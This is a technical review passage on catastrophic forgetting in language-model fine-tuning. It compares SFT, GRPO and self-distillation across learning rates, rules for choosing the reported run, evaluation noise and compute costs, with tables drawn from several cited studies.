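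The re-runs also cover only Llama models, so they don't show whether a lower learning rate would remove the 14.6-point drop that Chen and colleagues found when they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU.

The largest omission is Countdown, where GRPO had its biggest lead. Joshi and colleagues left it out because the released demonstrations contain no reasoning. If the original SFT runs used the same demonstrations, SFT taught the model to answer with only an equation, while GRPO let it work through the puzzle first. That would make Countdown harder to learn with SFT, and it could also explain some of the forgetting, because a model that has learned to skip the reasoning will do badly on MATH.

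Chen and colleagues' AlpacaEval results also fit this explanation. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of GPT-4. After SFT on Countdown, the 8B Llama model's win rate fell from 41.6% to 0, and the 7B Qwen model's fell from 36.5% to 0.4%. After GRPO, the rates were 42.0% and 34.6%. A model that has learned to reply with a bare equation would lose nearly every comparison, even if its other abilities were intact. But an excessive learning rate could have caused the same drop, and separating the two causes would require SFT on worked solutions at several learning rates.

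### Learning two tasks in a row

In a later paper on self-distillation, Shenfeld and others had a model learn one skill after another. Joshi and colleagues also repeated this experiment, training Qwen 2.5 7B by SFT on science questions for two epochs and then on tool use for two more.

With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 32 in both stages, the model reached 64.3% on tool use but forgot the science catastrophically and lost some of its general abilities. When the tool-use stage instead used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, with the science stage unchanged, the model learned tool use and kept both the science and its general abilities about as well as under SDFT, the on-policy method that the earlier paper proposed. Another run added bar exam questions as a third stage, also without catastrophic forgetting.

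The experiment is strong evidence that off-policy training doesn't have to overwrite the previous task, since both versions used the same data and differed only in the settings of the second stage. It included no RL run, so it doesn't show whether RL would have forgotten less.

### Conflicting results on science questions

The two sides disagree most directly about SFT on chemistry questions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the 3B, 7B and 14B models all reached high accuracy only with a substantial loss on older benchmarks. Joshi and colleagues trained the 7B and 14B models on questions from the same collection. The 7B model's accuracy on the questions rose from 33.9% to 68.6%, while its average on older abilities fell from 61.9% to 60.5%. The 14B model's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 69.5%, while its average on older abilities fell from 66.1% to 64.8%.

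The set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Shenfeld and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | written by GPT-4o | released with the later paper on self-distillation |
| Learning rates | five, from 0.00001 to 0.00009 | seven for 7B, from 0.000005 to 0.0001; six for 14B, from 0.00001 |
| Batch sizes | 16, 32, 64, 128 | 16, 32, 64 |
| Epochs | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Warm-up | 50 updates | 10% of all updates |
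| Older abilities | six benchmarks | nine categories, including mathematics and safety |
| Result | curve fitted to the best runs | chosen run, averaged over three repeats |

The range of learning rates is an unlikely explanation. At both model sizes, Joshi and colleagues chose an SFT run with a learning rate of 0.00003 and a batch size of 16, a combination that Shenfeld and colleagues also list in their sweep. If Shenfeld and colleagues ran the whole sweep at the larger model sizes, they trained models with nearly the same settings.

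The choice of older abilities doesn't easily explain the conflict either. On the six abilities that both groups tested, the average drops in the newer results are even smaller, at 0.8 points for the 7B model and 0.1 for the 14B model. The 7B average includes a 9.0-point drop on IFEval and a 5.8-point gain on coding, where Joshi and colleagues had added a second test to the one in the earlier study. If coding had stayed level, the average drop at 7B would still have been only 1.8 points.

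The demonstrations could still explain why the two groups' results differ, because the groups may have trained on different answers to the same questions. They may also mean different things by "high accuracy". Another 7B run by Joshi and colleagues gained 2.2 points more on the science questions and lost 7.1 points more on the older abilities. Both groups therefore found a steep loss near the top of the accuracy range, and they may disagree mainly about where it begins. The curves that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to their results would blur that starting point.

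These differences may not fully explain the conflicting results. When Joshi and colleagues tried to reproduce the self-distillation paper's results, they had trouble getting SFT to cause as much forgetting as reported, even when they chose runs only by their score on the new task. They don't know why. Neither group trained the 7B or 14B model on these questions with RL, so resolving the discrepancy would show how much SFT makes these models forget, but not whether RL makes them forget less.

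### Why the size of a step should matter

It isn't obvious that a low learning rate should reduce forgetting at equal task gain, because two models that have learned the new task equally well might have changed equally, whether they took a few large steps or many small ones.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that among models with the same SFT loss, those trained at higher learning rates had lower average scores on six general tests. They trained four one-billion-parameter models on a set of assistant dialogues, using a range of learning rates.

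They also compared each model's activations with those of the starting model. A layer's activations vary mostly along certain directions, and the angle between these directions before and after training measures how much training changed the model's internal features. At the same loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles.

Their proposed explanation starts with the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss only at the model's current weights. The further a step goes, the more out of date that slope becomes, and the less each extra bit of movement reduces the loss. Rofin and colleagues examined points along individual steps during the first 100 updates of one model. On average, the loss fell with diminishing returns as the step got longer, while the angle grew roughly in proportion to step length.

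Suppose a full step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the features by 1 degree, while a half step lowers the loss by 0.07 and rotates them by 0.5 degrees. If these effects add up across steps, lowering the loss by 0.70 takes either seven full steps, which rotate the features by 7 degrees, or ten half steps, which rotate them by 5 degrees. The smaller steps preserve more of the old model, but the run needs more of them. A low learning rate therefore works better with small batches, which allow more steps on the same amount of data.

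The same effect appeared in a toy network with 100 features, some useful for the old task, some for the new one and some for both. Large steps erased old features that the new task didn't need, while small steps fitted the new data and left the model closer to where it started.

The highest safe learning rate depends on the model. Rofin and colleagues use the term sharpness for how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. In a sharper model, the slope changes faster as the weights move, so a given learning rate does more damage. They found that models became sharper late in pretraining, as developers lowered the pretraining learning rate, and that these later versions forgot more when fine-tuned at a high learning rate. A study that uses the same learning rate for two model families may therefore test one much more harshly than the other.

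Most of these experiments used models with one to three billion weights. Models with equal SFT loss can also differ in accuracy on a new task. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that lowering the pretraining learning rate causes the sharpness is mainly correlational. But the central result, that step size affects forgetting even at equal loss, agrees well with the re-runs on Llama.

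The training data affect how large a step a model can tolerate, too. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on the forgetting that one update can cause, which grows in proportion to

$$\eta \sqrt{L}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the current training loss. At the same learning rate, the limit is about two and a half times as high for a demonstration whose tokens the model gives a probability of 0.5 as for one whose tokens it gives 0.9. Demonstrations from another model tend to be less familiar than the model's own answers, so they may call for a lower learning rate.

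The upper limit on forgetting suggests that large steps are riskiest at the start of training, when the loss is highest, though actual forgetting may be lower than the limit. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes a schedule that keeps the learning rate low while the loss is high and raises it as the model learns. The cosine schedule in the SFT runs on Llama instead lowers the rate over most of training.

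### Low learning rates on other tasks

Two further studies tested SFT with low learning rates on specialized tasks. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) used medical calculations (MedCalc) and a shopping-search dataset (ESCI). It found that a smaller learning rate largely prevented the loss of general abilities and gave similar performance on the new task. A wider range of learning rates was acceptable when the demonstrations contained only the answer label.

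They also noticed that models already predict most tokens in the demonstrations confidently. They suspect that the few difficult tokens cause a disproportionate share of the forgetting, and they propose giving those tokens less weight in the loss. Their suspicion fits the idea that a given learning rate causes more forgetting when the text is unfamiliar to the model.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*. They trained two 3B models on MedCalc, on IFEval and on iGSM, a set of artificial school mathematics problems. They compared SFT at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.000001. The lower rate is a tenth of the lowest in Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model sweep. The drops below are averages over their six general tests: one of knowledge and reasoning, four of coding, and Countdown.

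| Model | New task | Gain at 0.00001 | Drop at 0.00001 | Gain at 0.000001 | Drop at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | iGSM | 81.6 | 55.4 | 74.6 | 7.5 |
| | MedCalc | 44.1 | 54.5 | 41.1 | 9.3 |
| | IFEval | 29.6 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | iGSM | 83.4 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 0.8 |
| | MedCalc | 46.9 | 40.4 | 43.5 | 1.8 |
| | IFEval | 30.0 | 6.3 | 28.6 | 2.9 |

The lower rate reduced forgetting in every row, and in four of them the model kept more than 90% of its task gain. In the other two it learned much less, as Chen and colleagues would have predicted. A learning rate that is safe for one model and task can cause severe forgetting with another. At the higher rate here, 0.00001, the 8B Llama model learned MMLU without forgetting anything, but training the Qwen model on iGSM reduced its average score for general abilities from 57.1% to 1.7%.

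Even at the lower learning rate, Qwen lost 7.5 points after iGSM and 9.3 after MedCalc. About half of the loss after iGSM came from Countdown, where accuracy fell from 22.5% to 0.4%. In one puzzle, the model had to make 78 from 55, 56 and 77. Before training, it found 77 + 56 − 55. After SFT at that rate, it defined variables in the style of the iGSM solutions and then answered that (55 + 56) × 77 equals 78.

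Marek and colleagues' work suggests that limited capacity might be one reason forgetting persists at a low learning rate. When they trained small models close to the limit of what they could store, the models could take in new information only by overwriting old knowledge. Limited capacity doesn't seem to be the main reason Qwen forgets when trained on iGSM. When Wang and colleagues repeated the low-rate training with models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, the drops were 7.8, 7.5 and 8.2 points, so more capacity didn't reduce them.

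Better settings might have reduced these losses, since Wang and colleagues tested only two learning rates, ten times apart, and used low-rate SFT as a baseline for their own method. That method trains the model towards a target partway between its current behaviour and that of an ordinary SFT model, and moves the target as training proceeds. On iGSM with the 3B Qwen model, it reached about the same accuracy as low-rate SFT (93.6% against 93.0%) and roughly halved the drop, from 7.5 points to 3.8. It used a fixed set of demonstrations, so at least about half of the drop under low-rate SFT was avoidable without on-policy data. They did not run GRPO on iGSM, so it is unknown whether RL would have avoided the rest.

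## Choosing the run that represents each method

A sweep produces dozens of runs per method, but a results table usually shows one. The rule for picking that run can change which method looks better, even if nobody disputes any individual result.

### Four selection rules

Write $\lambda$ for a combination of settings, and $g(\lambda)$ and $d(\lambda)$ for the gain and drop of the run that used it. The gain-only rule takes the run with the highest accuracy on the new task:

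$$\lambda^{*} = \arg\max_{\lambda}\; g(\lambda)$$

This is normal practice when nobody is worried about forgetting. Joshi and colleagues propose two alternatives. Their joint rule subtracts the drop from the gain and takes the run with the highest result:

$$\lambda^{*} = \arg\max_{\lambda}\; \left[\,g(\lambda) - d(\lambda)\,\right]$$

Their budget rule sets a limit $\epsilon$ on forgetting and takes the highest gain within it:

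$$\lambda^{*} = \arg\max_{\lambda}\; g(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\lambda) \le \epsilon$$

The fixed-gain rule sets a minimum gain $g_0$ and takes the run that forgot least while reaching it:

$$\lambda^{*} = \arg\min_{\lambda}\; d(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\lambda) \ge g_0$$

This is the same as reading a frontier at one level of gain. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* does this with loss, taking the lowest loss on the original training text among runs whose loss on the new text is below a threshold. Marek and colleagues instead matched gain during training. They trained small models on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates until all had the same Spanish loss.

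Suppose a team trains four models with each method:

| Run | Gain | Drop | Gain minus drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-A | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| SFT-B | 21 | 3 | 18 |
| SFT-C | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| SFT-D | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| RL-A | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| RL-B | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| RL-C | 23 | 4 | 19 |
| RL-D | 25 | 7 | 18 |

Each rule gives a different SFT run, and the lead changes hands:

| Rule | SFT run | RL run | Ahead on the rule's own measure |
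|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-only | SFT-D, gain 26 | RL-D, gain 25 | SFT by 1 |
| Joint | SFT-B, 18 | RL-C, 19 | RL by 1 |
| Budget of 2 points | SFT-A, gain 16 | RL-B, gain 15 | SFT by 1 |
| Gain of at least 22 | SFT-C, drop 8 | RL-C, drop 4 | RL by 4 |

A paper that used the gain-only rule would report that SFT learned one point more than RL and forgot twice as much (14 points against 7). Readers would probably conclude that SFT forgets badly, and they would not see SFT-B, which lost only 3 points.

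The choice of threshold can also change which method wins. With a forgetting budget of 4 points instead of 2, RL wins, gaining 23 points to SFT's 21. With a minimum gain of 20 points instead of 22, SFT wins, losing 3 points to RL's 4. Researchers who set the threshold after seeing the results can choose which method wins, so they should fix it beforehand or report results for several thresholds.

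The joint rule has no threshold, but it gives a point on the new task the same weight as a point on the average of the old ones. If that average covers nine benchmarks, a run could gain 10 points on the new task, lose 81 points on a single old benchmark, and still score higher than the untrained model. A developer who cares most about one ability, such as refusing harmful requests, would need to give it more weight or limit how far it can drop.

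### How self-distillation works

The most careful test of these rules compares SFT with SDFT, the on-policy method in which a model learns from a copy of itself. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed SDFT in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* for developers who have demonstrations but no program to check answers, so they can't use the kind of RL described so far.

SDFT uses two versions of one model. The student gets only the prompt and generates an answer. The teacher gets the prompt and a demonstration, and computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

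Take the earlier prompt about the sum of the primes below 20, and suppose the student has written "2, 3, 5, 7" and is about to add 9. The teacher has the demonstration's list of primes in its prompt, so it gives 11 a much higher probability than 9, and the student learns to do the same. Where the two already agree, the student hardly changes. For one answer, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

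where $p_t$ is the student's probabilities for the next token at position $t$ of its own answer, and $q_t$ is the teacher's at the same position. Training averages this loss over many prompts. The teacher's weights, $\bar{\theta}$, follow the student's weights, $\theta$, as a moving average:

$$\bar{\theta}_k = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{\theta}_{k-1} + \alpha\,\theta_k$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, each update moves the teacher 1% of the way towards the student. When Shenfeld and colleagues froze the teacher instead, the student learned less. When they used the current student as its own teacher, training became unstable.

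SDFT needs a model that can make good use of a demonstration in its prompt. The 7B Qwen model solved 42% of tool-use problems without a demonstration and 100% with one, so it made an excellent teacher. The 3B model was a weaker teacher, and at that size SDFT did worse than SFT on chemistry questions.

Shenfeld and colleagues picked the run for each method by the gain-only rule. In their original results for the 7B model on chemistry, SFT reached 66.2% and SDFT reached 70.2%. The average on six older benchmarks fell from 65.5% to 53.4% under SFT, but only to 64.5% under SDFT.

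### SFT against SDFT under different rules

Joshi and colleagues repeated this comparison on the same 7B model with a wider sweep. They trained it separately on chemistry questions, tool use and US bar exam questions, for two epochs each. They measured forgetting in nine categories: coding, following instructions, resisting falsehoods, general knowledge, common sense, pronoun reference, mathematics, resisting jailbreaks and refusing harmful requests.

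The SFT sweep combined seven learning rates with three batch sizes, making 21 settings. The SDFT sweep used the same values with two choices of $\alpha$, making 42. Each setting had three runs, each with a different seed, the starting number for random choices such as the order of the examples.

They split the test questions in two, using a validation set to pick the settings and a separate test set to report the result. Chemistry had 100 validation questions and 407 test questions, and the bar exam had 230 and 920. Tool use had only 97 questions in all, so they used all of them for both purposes. These are the results, in points, with small discrepancies due to rounding:

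| New task | Method | Joint rule: gain | Joint rule: drop | Gain minus drop | Gain-only rule: gain | Gain-only rule: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 6.4 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.8 | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 26.4 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 21.3 | 26.8 | 8.5 |

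In chemistry, choosing the SFT run by new-task accuracy alone gives 2.2 points more gain than the joint rule, but 7.1 points more forgetting. The choice of rule also changes which method forgets less. SFT forgets 2.1 points more than SDFT under the gain-only rule and 1.8 points less under the joint rule.

Under the joint rule, the two methods are within a point of each other in chemistry and tool use, which is too close to say which is better. SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam, where it gains more and forgets less. It had a similar lead with the 14B model, where SFT gained 19.9 points and lost 5.3, while SDFT gained 24.6 and lost 3.0. Retuning therefore doesn't remove every advantage of this on-policy method.

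The budget rule exaggerates that lead on the 7B model. With 3 points of forgetting allowed, SDFT gains 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT gains 7.3, a lead of 11.2 points, compared with 3.4 under the joint rule. The size of this lead depends partly on the spacing of the learning-rate grid, because a finer grid might contain an SFT run that fits the budget and gains more than 7.3 points.

### Is tolerance of bad settings an advantage?

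Joshi and colleagues also found that SDFT tolerates a wider range of learning rates. As the learning rate rises, both methods pass from mild forgetting (more than 2 points) to catastrophic forgetting (more than 12), but the gap between the learning rates where each begins is wider for SDFT on all three tasks. Once forgetting is catastrophic, SDFT also loses fewer points, especially on tool use and the bar exam.

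According to the gain-only columns of the table, a developer who never tested the old abilities would have lost 8.5, 2.8 and 9.9 points on them with SFT, and 6.4, 2.1 and 8.5 with SDFT. SDFT is safer in each case, but only by about 1 to 2 points, and it still needs a check on retention. On the bar exam, choosing the SDFT run without considering retention adds 3.1 points of forgetting for 0.1 points of gain.

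Researchers who study optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, have long asked whether tolerance counts as a merit. *DeepOBS* (2019), a set of benchmark problems for optimizers, treats ease of tuning as a relevant characteristic of a method. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) discusses tunability, the difference in performance between a method's default settings and its best ones. A method with low tunability performs nearly its best without a search.

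If a developer can test everything that matters and run a sweep, a method's tolerance of different learning rates only saves tuning. For example, *Forget About It* (2025) compares plain fine-tuning on four tasks in a row with SFA, a method meant to reduce forgetting. At a shared learning rate of 0.00001, SFA finished 10.3 points more accurate on average. The lead shrank to 1.1 points, give or take 1.8, when each method used the best of three learning rates, mostly because plain fine-tuning did better at half the shared rate.

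But developers often can't test everything that matters. Some abilities have no benchmark, and a developer may not know which ones users rely on. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) raises a related objection to tuning when a model learns tasks one after another. Choosing settings by their results on all the tasks uses data the learner isn't supposed to have yet, so the paper advises against methods whose settings strongly affect the results.

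No known warning sign can replace the missing tests, either. Joshi and colleagues tracked the loss on the new task and several measures of how far the weights had moved, and none distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that didn't. When nobody can measure forgetting, a method that causes less of it at a badly chosen learning rate has a real advantage.

A fair test of that advantage would take settings chosen on some tasks and apply them unchanged to others, as *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) recommends. The published SDFT results only hint at what such a test would show. On the 7B model, the joint rule gave SFT learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.00005 across the three tasks, and SDFT rates of 0.00003 or 0.00004. On the 14B model, SFT's best rates ranged from 0.00002 to 0.00004, and SDFT's from 0.00001 to 0.00005. So it isn't clear that settings chosen for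 one task carry over better under SDFT.

SDFT's tolerance also doesn't seem to come from on-policy data alone. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) had larger models teach smaller ones and separately varied who wrote the training answers (the student or the teacher), the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the average on seven older benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whoever wrote the answers. The teacher in these experiments was a separate, larger model, whereas SDFT's teacher starts as the same model as the student and changes slowly, which may explain SDFT's tolerance.

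Tolerance in retention doesn't guarantee that the model learns, either. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran SDFT on four other models while developing a rival method. These are their tool-use results, with the older abilities averaged over five benchmarks:

| Model | Tool use before | After SFT | After SDFT | Older abilities before | After SFT | After SDFT |
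|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 34.0 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 64.4 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B (base) | 36.1 | 62.9 | 60.8 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6 | 66.0 | 35.1 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B (base) | 55.7 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 59.1 |

Under SDFT, the Llama model kept all its older abilities but got worse at tool use, the task it was training on. The larger Qwen 3 model forgot more under SDFT than under SFT. Zhu and colleagues tried other learning rates for SDFT and found only marginal improvements, but they did this on news questions, so a poor learning rate might still explain why Llama got worse at tool use. They also trained for four epochs instead of two, and updated only a small set of added weights in the two 8B models.

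### What 97 questions can show

The two SFT runs on tool use described earlier scored 67.35% at a high learning rate and 66.32% at a low one. The 1.03-point difference is one question out of 97.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the researchers had drawn a different set of equally good questions. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $N$ questions, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N}}$$

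With $p = 0.67$ and $N = 97$, the standard error is 4.8 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this total noise and divides it into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because another set of questions might be easier or harder. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only prediction noise.

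Comparing two models question by question (a paired comparison) can detect smaller gaps than comparing their overall scores, because both models benefit from the same easy questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends reporting paired differences with their standard errors. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a 164-question coding test that several of these studies use to measure forgetting. If two models score about 50%, an unpaired difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

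Wang finds that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. Two single runs on the tool-use test would therefore have to differ by about 9 points for the difference to be significant. Averaging over three seeds helps, but the low learning rate's true accuracy could still be several points lower or higher, so the test can't establish that it learned equally well. The evidence for a difference in forgetting is much stronger. The two runs differ by 9.3 points on the average of the six older benchmarks, and the same formula gives a standard error of about 0.8 points for that average.

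A small spread between seeds can make a gap between methods look more reliable than it is. Zhu and colleagues repeated their tool-use experiments with five seeds on three models and got standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.8 points, less than one question. Every seed faced the same 97 questions, so the spread doesn't reflect how much scores would vary with a different set of questions. On Qwen 3 4B, SFT averaged 63.2% and SDFT 61.2%, a gap that is large relative to the seed spread but amounts to only two questions. The 30-point gap on the Llama model is far too large for the choice of questions to explain.

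### The luck of the best run

Picking the best run of a sweep adds another error, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) sets out the calculation. If $F(v)$ is the probability that one run scores at most $v$, the probability that the best of $n$ independent runs scores at most $v$ is

$$\Pr\left(\max\{V_1,\dots,V_n\} \le v\right) = F(v)^n$$

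Suppose all the settings in a sweep are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise. On average, the best of 10 runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of 80 about 2.4. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the best score will be too high by about 3.1 points on average with 10 runs and 4.9 with 80.

These sizes come from *RL's Razor*, where Shenfeld and colleagues list 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL. On these assumptions, SFT would start with a spurious lead of 1.8 points. The real bias is probably smaller, for two reasons. Some settings perform too badly to be selected, even with favorable noise. Some noise also affects all runs equally, as when an easy set of questions raises every score, and only noise that differs between runs adds to the bias.

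Reporting the selected run's score on questions that weren't used to select it removes the inflation, but a different run may still have been better. With 100 validation questions in chemistry, the standard error of a score near 70% is 4.6 points, so luck could easily decide between two settings that differ by 2 points. In tool use, the inflation remains because the same 97 questions were used for selection and reporting. Joshi and colleagues had tried validation questions drawn from the training data, but these were too unlike the test to identify good runs. On their other tasks, using all the questions for both purposes led to the same conclusions as splitting them.

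More validation questions help only a little when the candidates are similar. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies how to choose among checkpoints saved during one SFT run. Raising the number of validation questions from 32 to 1,024 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 0.87 points, but it remained unclear whether choosing was better than keeping the last checkpoint.

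Like the questions, the seeds used for tuning need to be separate from those used for the final results. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a large comparison of optimizers, used one set of seeds for tuning and ten new ones for the final results. Repeating the tuning with other seeds sometimes led to different settings, which could change the ranking of the optimizers. A lead of a point or two after one round of tuning may therefore disappear if the tuning is repeated.

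### Equal chances to find good settings

Even apart from luck, a method with more runs has more chances to include a good setting. The original SDFT study lists 18 combinations for SFT and 54 for SDFT, and the later comparison lists 21 and 42. Both imbalances favour SDFT, so extra tuning of SFT can't explain why it ties with SDFT in chemistry and tool use.

*DeepOBS* recommends giving every method the same computing budget for tuning, particularly when one has more settings to tune than another. An on-policy run uses more compute because it has to generate answers, so the same budget allows fewer of them. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposes replacing the single winner with a curve that shows the expected validation score of the best of one run, two runs and so on, up to the full sweep. In its example, a simple text classifier did better than a neural network at budgets of up to 10 runs, but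 worse at larger ones.

Such curves for SFT and SDFT would make the argument about tolerance measurable. If SDFT is more tolerant, its curve should start higher and flatten sooner. SFT might catch up after 5 runs or 20, and a developer could see which method is better for the number of runs they can do.

In a related field, *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-tested ten variants of LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, and tuned the learning rate for each. With this equal tuning, the original LoRA often matched or beat the newer versions, whose claimed advantages had depended largely on poorly chosen learning rates.

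### Tuning with fewer tests and fewer runs

Testing nine categories of old abilities after every run of a sweep takes a lot of compute, and Joshi and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce it. The first is to test only a few categories, because scores in most of the nine rise and fall together across settings. On chemistry, 23 of the 84 possible sets of three categories led to the same SFT and SDFT settings as the full set.

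From those 23 triplets they picked general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH) and refusal of harmful requests (WildGuardTest), then used only these three benchmarks for tool use and the bar exam. This again led to exactly the same settings as using all nine. Twelve of the 23 triplets did equally well, so the result didn't depend on a lucky pick. Twenty of the 23 lost less than 1 point of gain minus drop on both tasks, and the other three lost less than 1.4.

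This shows that three categories can predict the average of these nine. It is weaker evidence about an ability that changes independently of the others, or that none of the nine categories test, because losing that ability would barely affect the three scores.

The developer can also save compute by trying fewer settings. The search starts with the smallest batch size and the middle one of the seven learning rates. If the model loses more than 2 points on its older abilities, the next run uses a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. Three runs are enough to narrow the seven rates to one. The developer then takes the run with the highest gain minus drop and tries a larger batch at the same rate. If that doesn't help, the search ends after four runs instead of 21.

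When applied to the existing SFT results for the 7B model, the search found the same settings as the full sweep in chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, its choice was 2.7 points worse in gain minus drop. The best SFT run there lost 9.9 points of older ability, far over the 2-point limit, so the search moved to lower learning rates and never tried the one the full sweep selected. The search therefore works best where SFT can learn the task with little forgetting. It would put SFT at a disadvantage on the bar exam, where SDFT already leads.

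## Steps, epochs and compute

One GRPO run can use about 85 times as much arithmetic as one SFT run on the same prompts, so giving both methods the same number of runs in a sweep does not equalize their compute. Researchers who want to give both methods equal resources have to choose whether to match update steps, prompts, trained tokens, arithmetic operations, hours, or total compute, including tuning and generating the teacher's answers. Run length also matters because older abilities can drop early in training and recover later, so the stopping point affects how much a method seems to forget.

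### What each kind of equality leaves out

Joshi and colleagues trained on a chemistry set of 2,674 questions. One epoch of SFT on it takes 21 update steps at a batch size of 128, or 168 at a batch size of 16. For GRPO, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled answers to 8 prompts at a time. If each set of 8 led to one update, an epoch on the same questions would take about 335 steps. Both runs would cover the same prompts, but GRPO would make 2 to 16 times as many updates. Matching the number of updates wouldn't make the runs equal either, because each GRPO update would use 512 answers and each SFT update at most 128.

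| What both runs share | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Update steps | answers per step, length of the answers |
| Prompts seen | answers per prompt, number of updates |
| Tokens trained on | the cost of generating those tokens |
| Arithmetic operations | hours, since generation is slow for the arithmetic it does |
| Hours | hardware and the quality of the software |
| Total cost | how many runs share the teacher's answers |

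The SFT sweep in *RL's Razor* used a 50-step warm-up. If it used the same 2,674 chemistry questions, the runs with a batch size of 128 ended after 21 or 42 steps, and the one-epoch runs with a batch size of 64 ended after 42. These runs make up 30 of the 80 combinations, and none would have reached its listed learning rate. They probably had too few steps to learn much, so fewer of the 80 combinations were a fair test of SFT on chemistry than the size of the grid suggests.

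### The arithmetic for one prompt

A common rule of thumb is that generating a token takes 2 operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and that training on a token takes 6. The extra 4 go on computing gradients. For a model with $N$ weights and an answer of $T$ tokens,

$$C_{\text{generate}} \approx 2NT \qquad\qquad C_{\text{train}} \approx 6NT$$

The language model in *RL's Razor* has 3 billion weights. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses an assumed length of 500 tokens for every answer, whatever its source. It leaves out the compute used to process the prompt.

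| Work on one prompt | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| SFT: train on one answer, once | 9 |
| GRPO: generate 64 answers | 192 |
| GRPO: train on 64 answers, once | 576 |
| GRPO: total | 768 |

SFT on one answer costs about 1/85 of a GRPO step with 64 sampled answers. If all answers are equally long, the ratio depends only on $G$, the number of answers GRPO samples for each prompt:

$$\frac{G\,(2+6)}{6} = \frac{4G}{3}$$

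Half of the GRPO settings in *RL's Razor* included a second update pass over each set of answers, which raises the ratio to about 149. Chen and colleagues sampled only 5 answers per prompt, which would give a ratio of 6.7, but their penalty for drifting from the starting model requires that model to process every answer too. This adds 2 operations per weight per token and raises the ratio to 8.3.

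These ratios leave out the compute used to generate the SFT demonstrations. For maths, Shenfeld and colleagues drew up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1, which uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token. Generating 16 solutions of 500 tokens each takes 592 trillion operations. The SFT pass brings the total to 601 trillion, or 78% of the compute used by GRPO.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If R1 had solved the problem at the first attempt and the sampling had stopped there, SFT would take 46 trillion operations in total, about 1/17 as many as GRPO. But R1 is a reasoning model and tends to write long answers. If its 16 solutions averaged 2,000 tokens and the small model's own answers still averaged 500, SFT would take about three times as many operations as GRPO. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the chemistry questions, because GPT-4o wrote those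 demonstrations and OpenAI hasn't published the model's size.

A developer can generate the teacher's answers once and reuse them in every SFT run, whereas GRPO has to generate new answers in each run. If Shenfeld and colleagues ran every combination in the two *RL's Razor* sweeps, the 80 SFT runs took about 1,080 trillion operations per maths problem in total, or 1,670 trillion with 16 teacher solutions included. The 10 GRPO runs took about 10,560 trillion, roughly six times the SFT total that includes teacher solutions. Giving SFT eight times as many runs is therefore unfair to RL if each method should have the same number of attempts, but quite generous to RL if each should have the same amount of compute.

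### Measured costs

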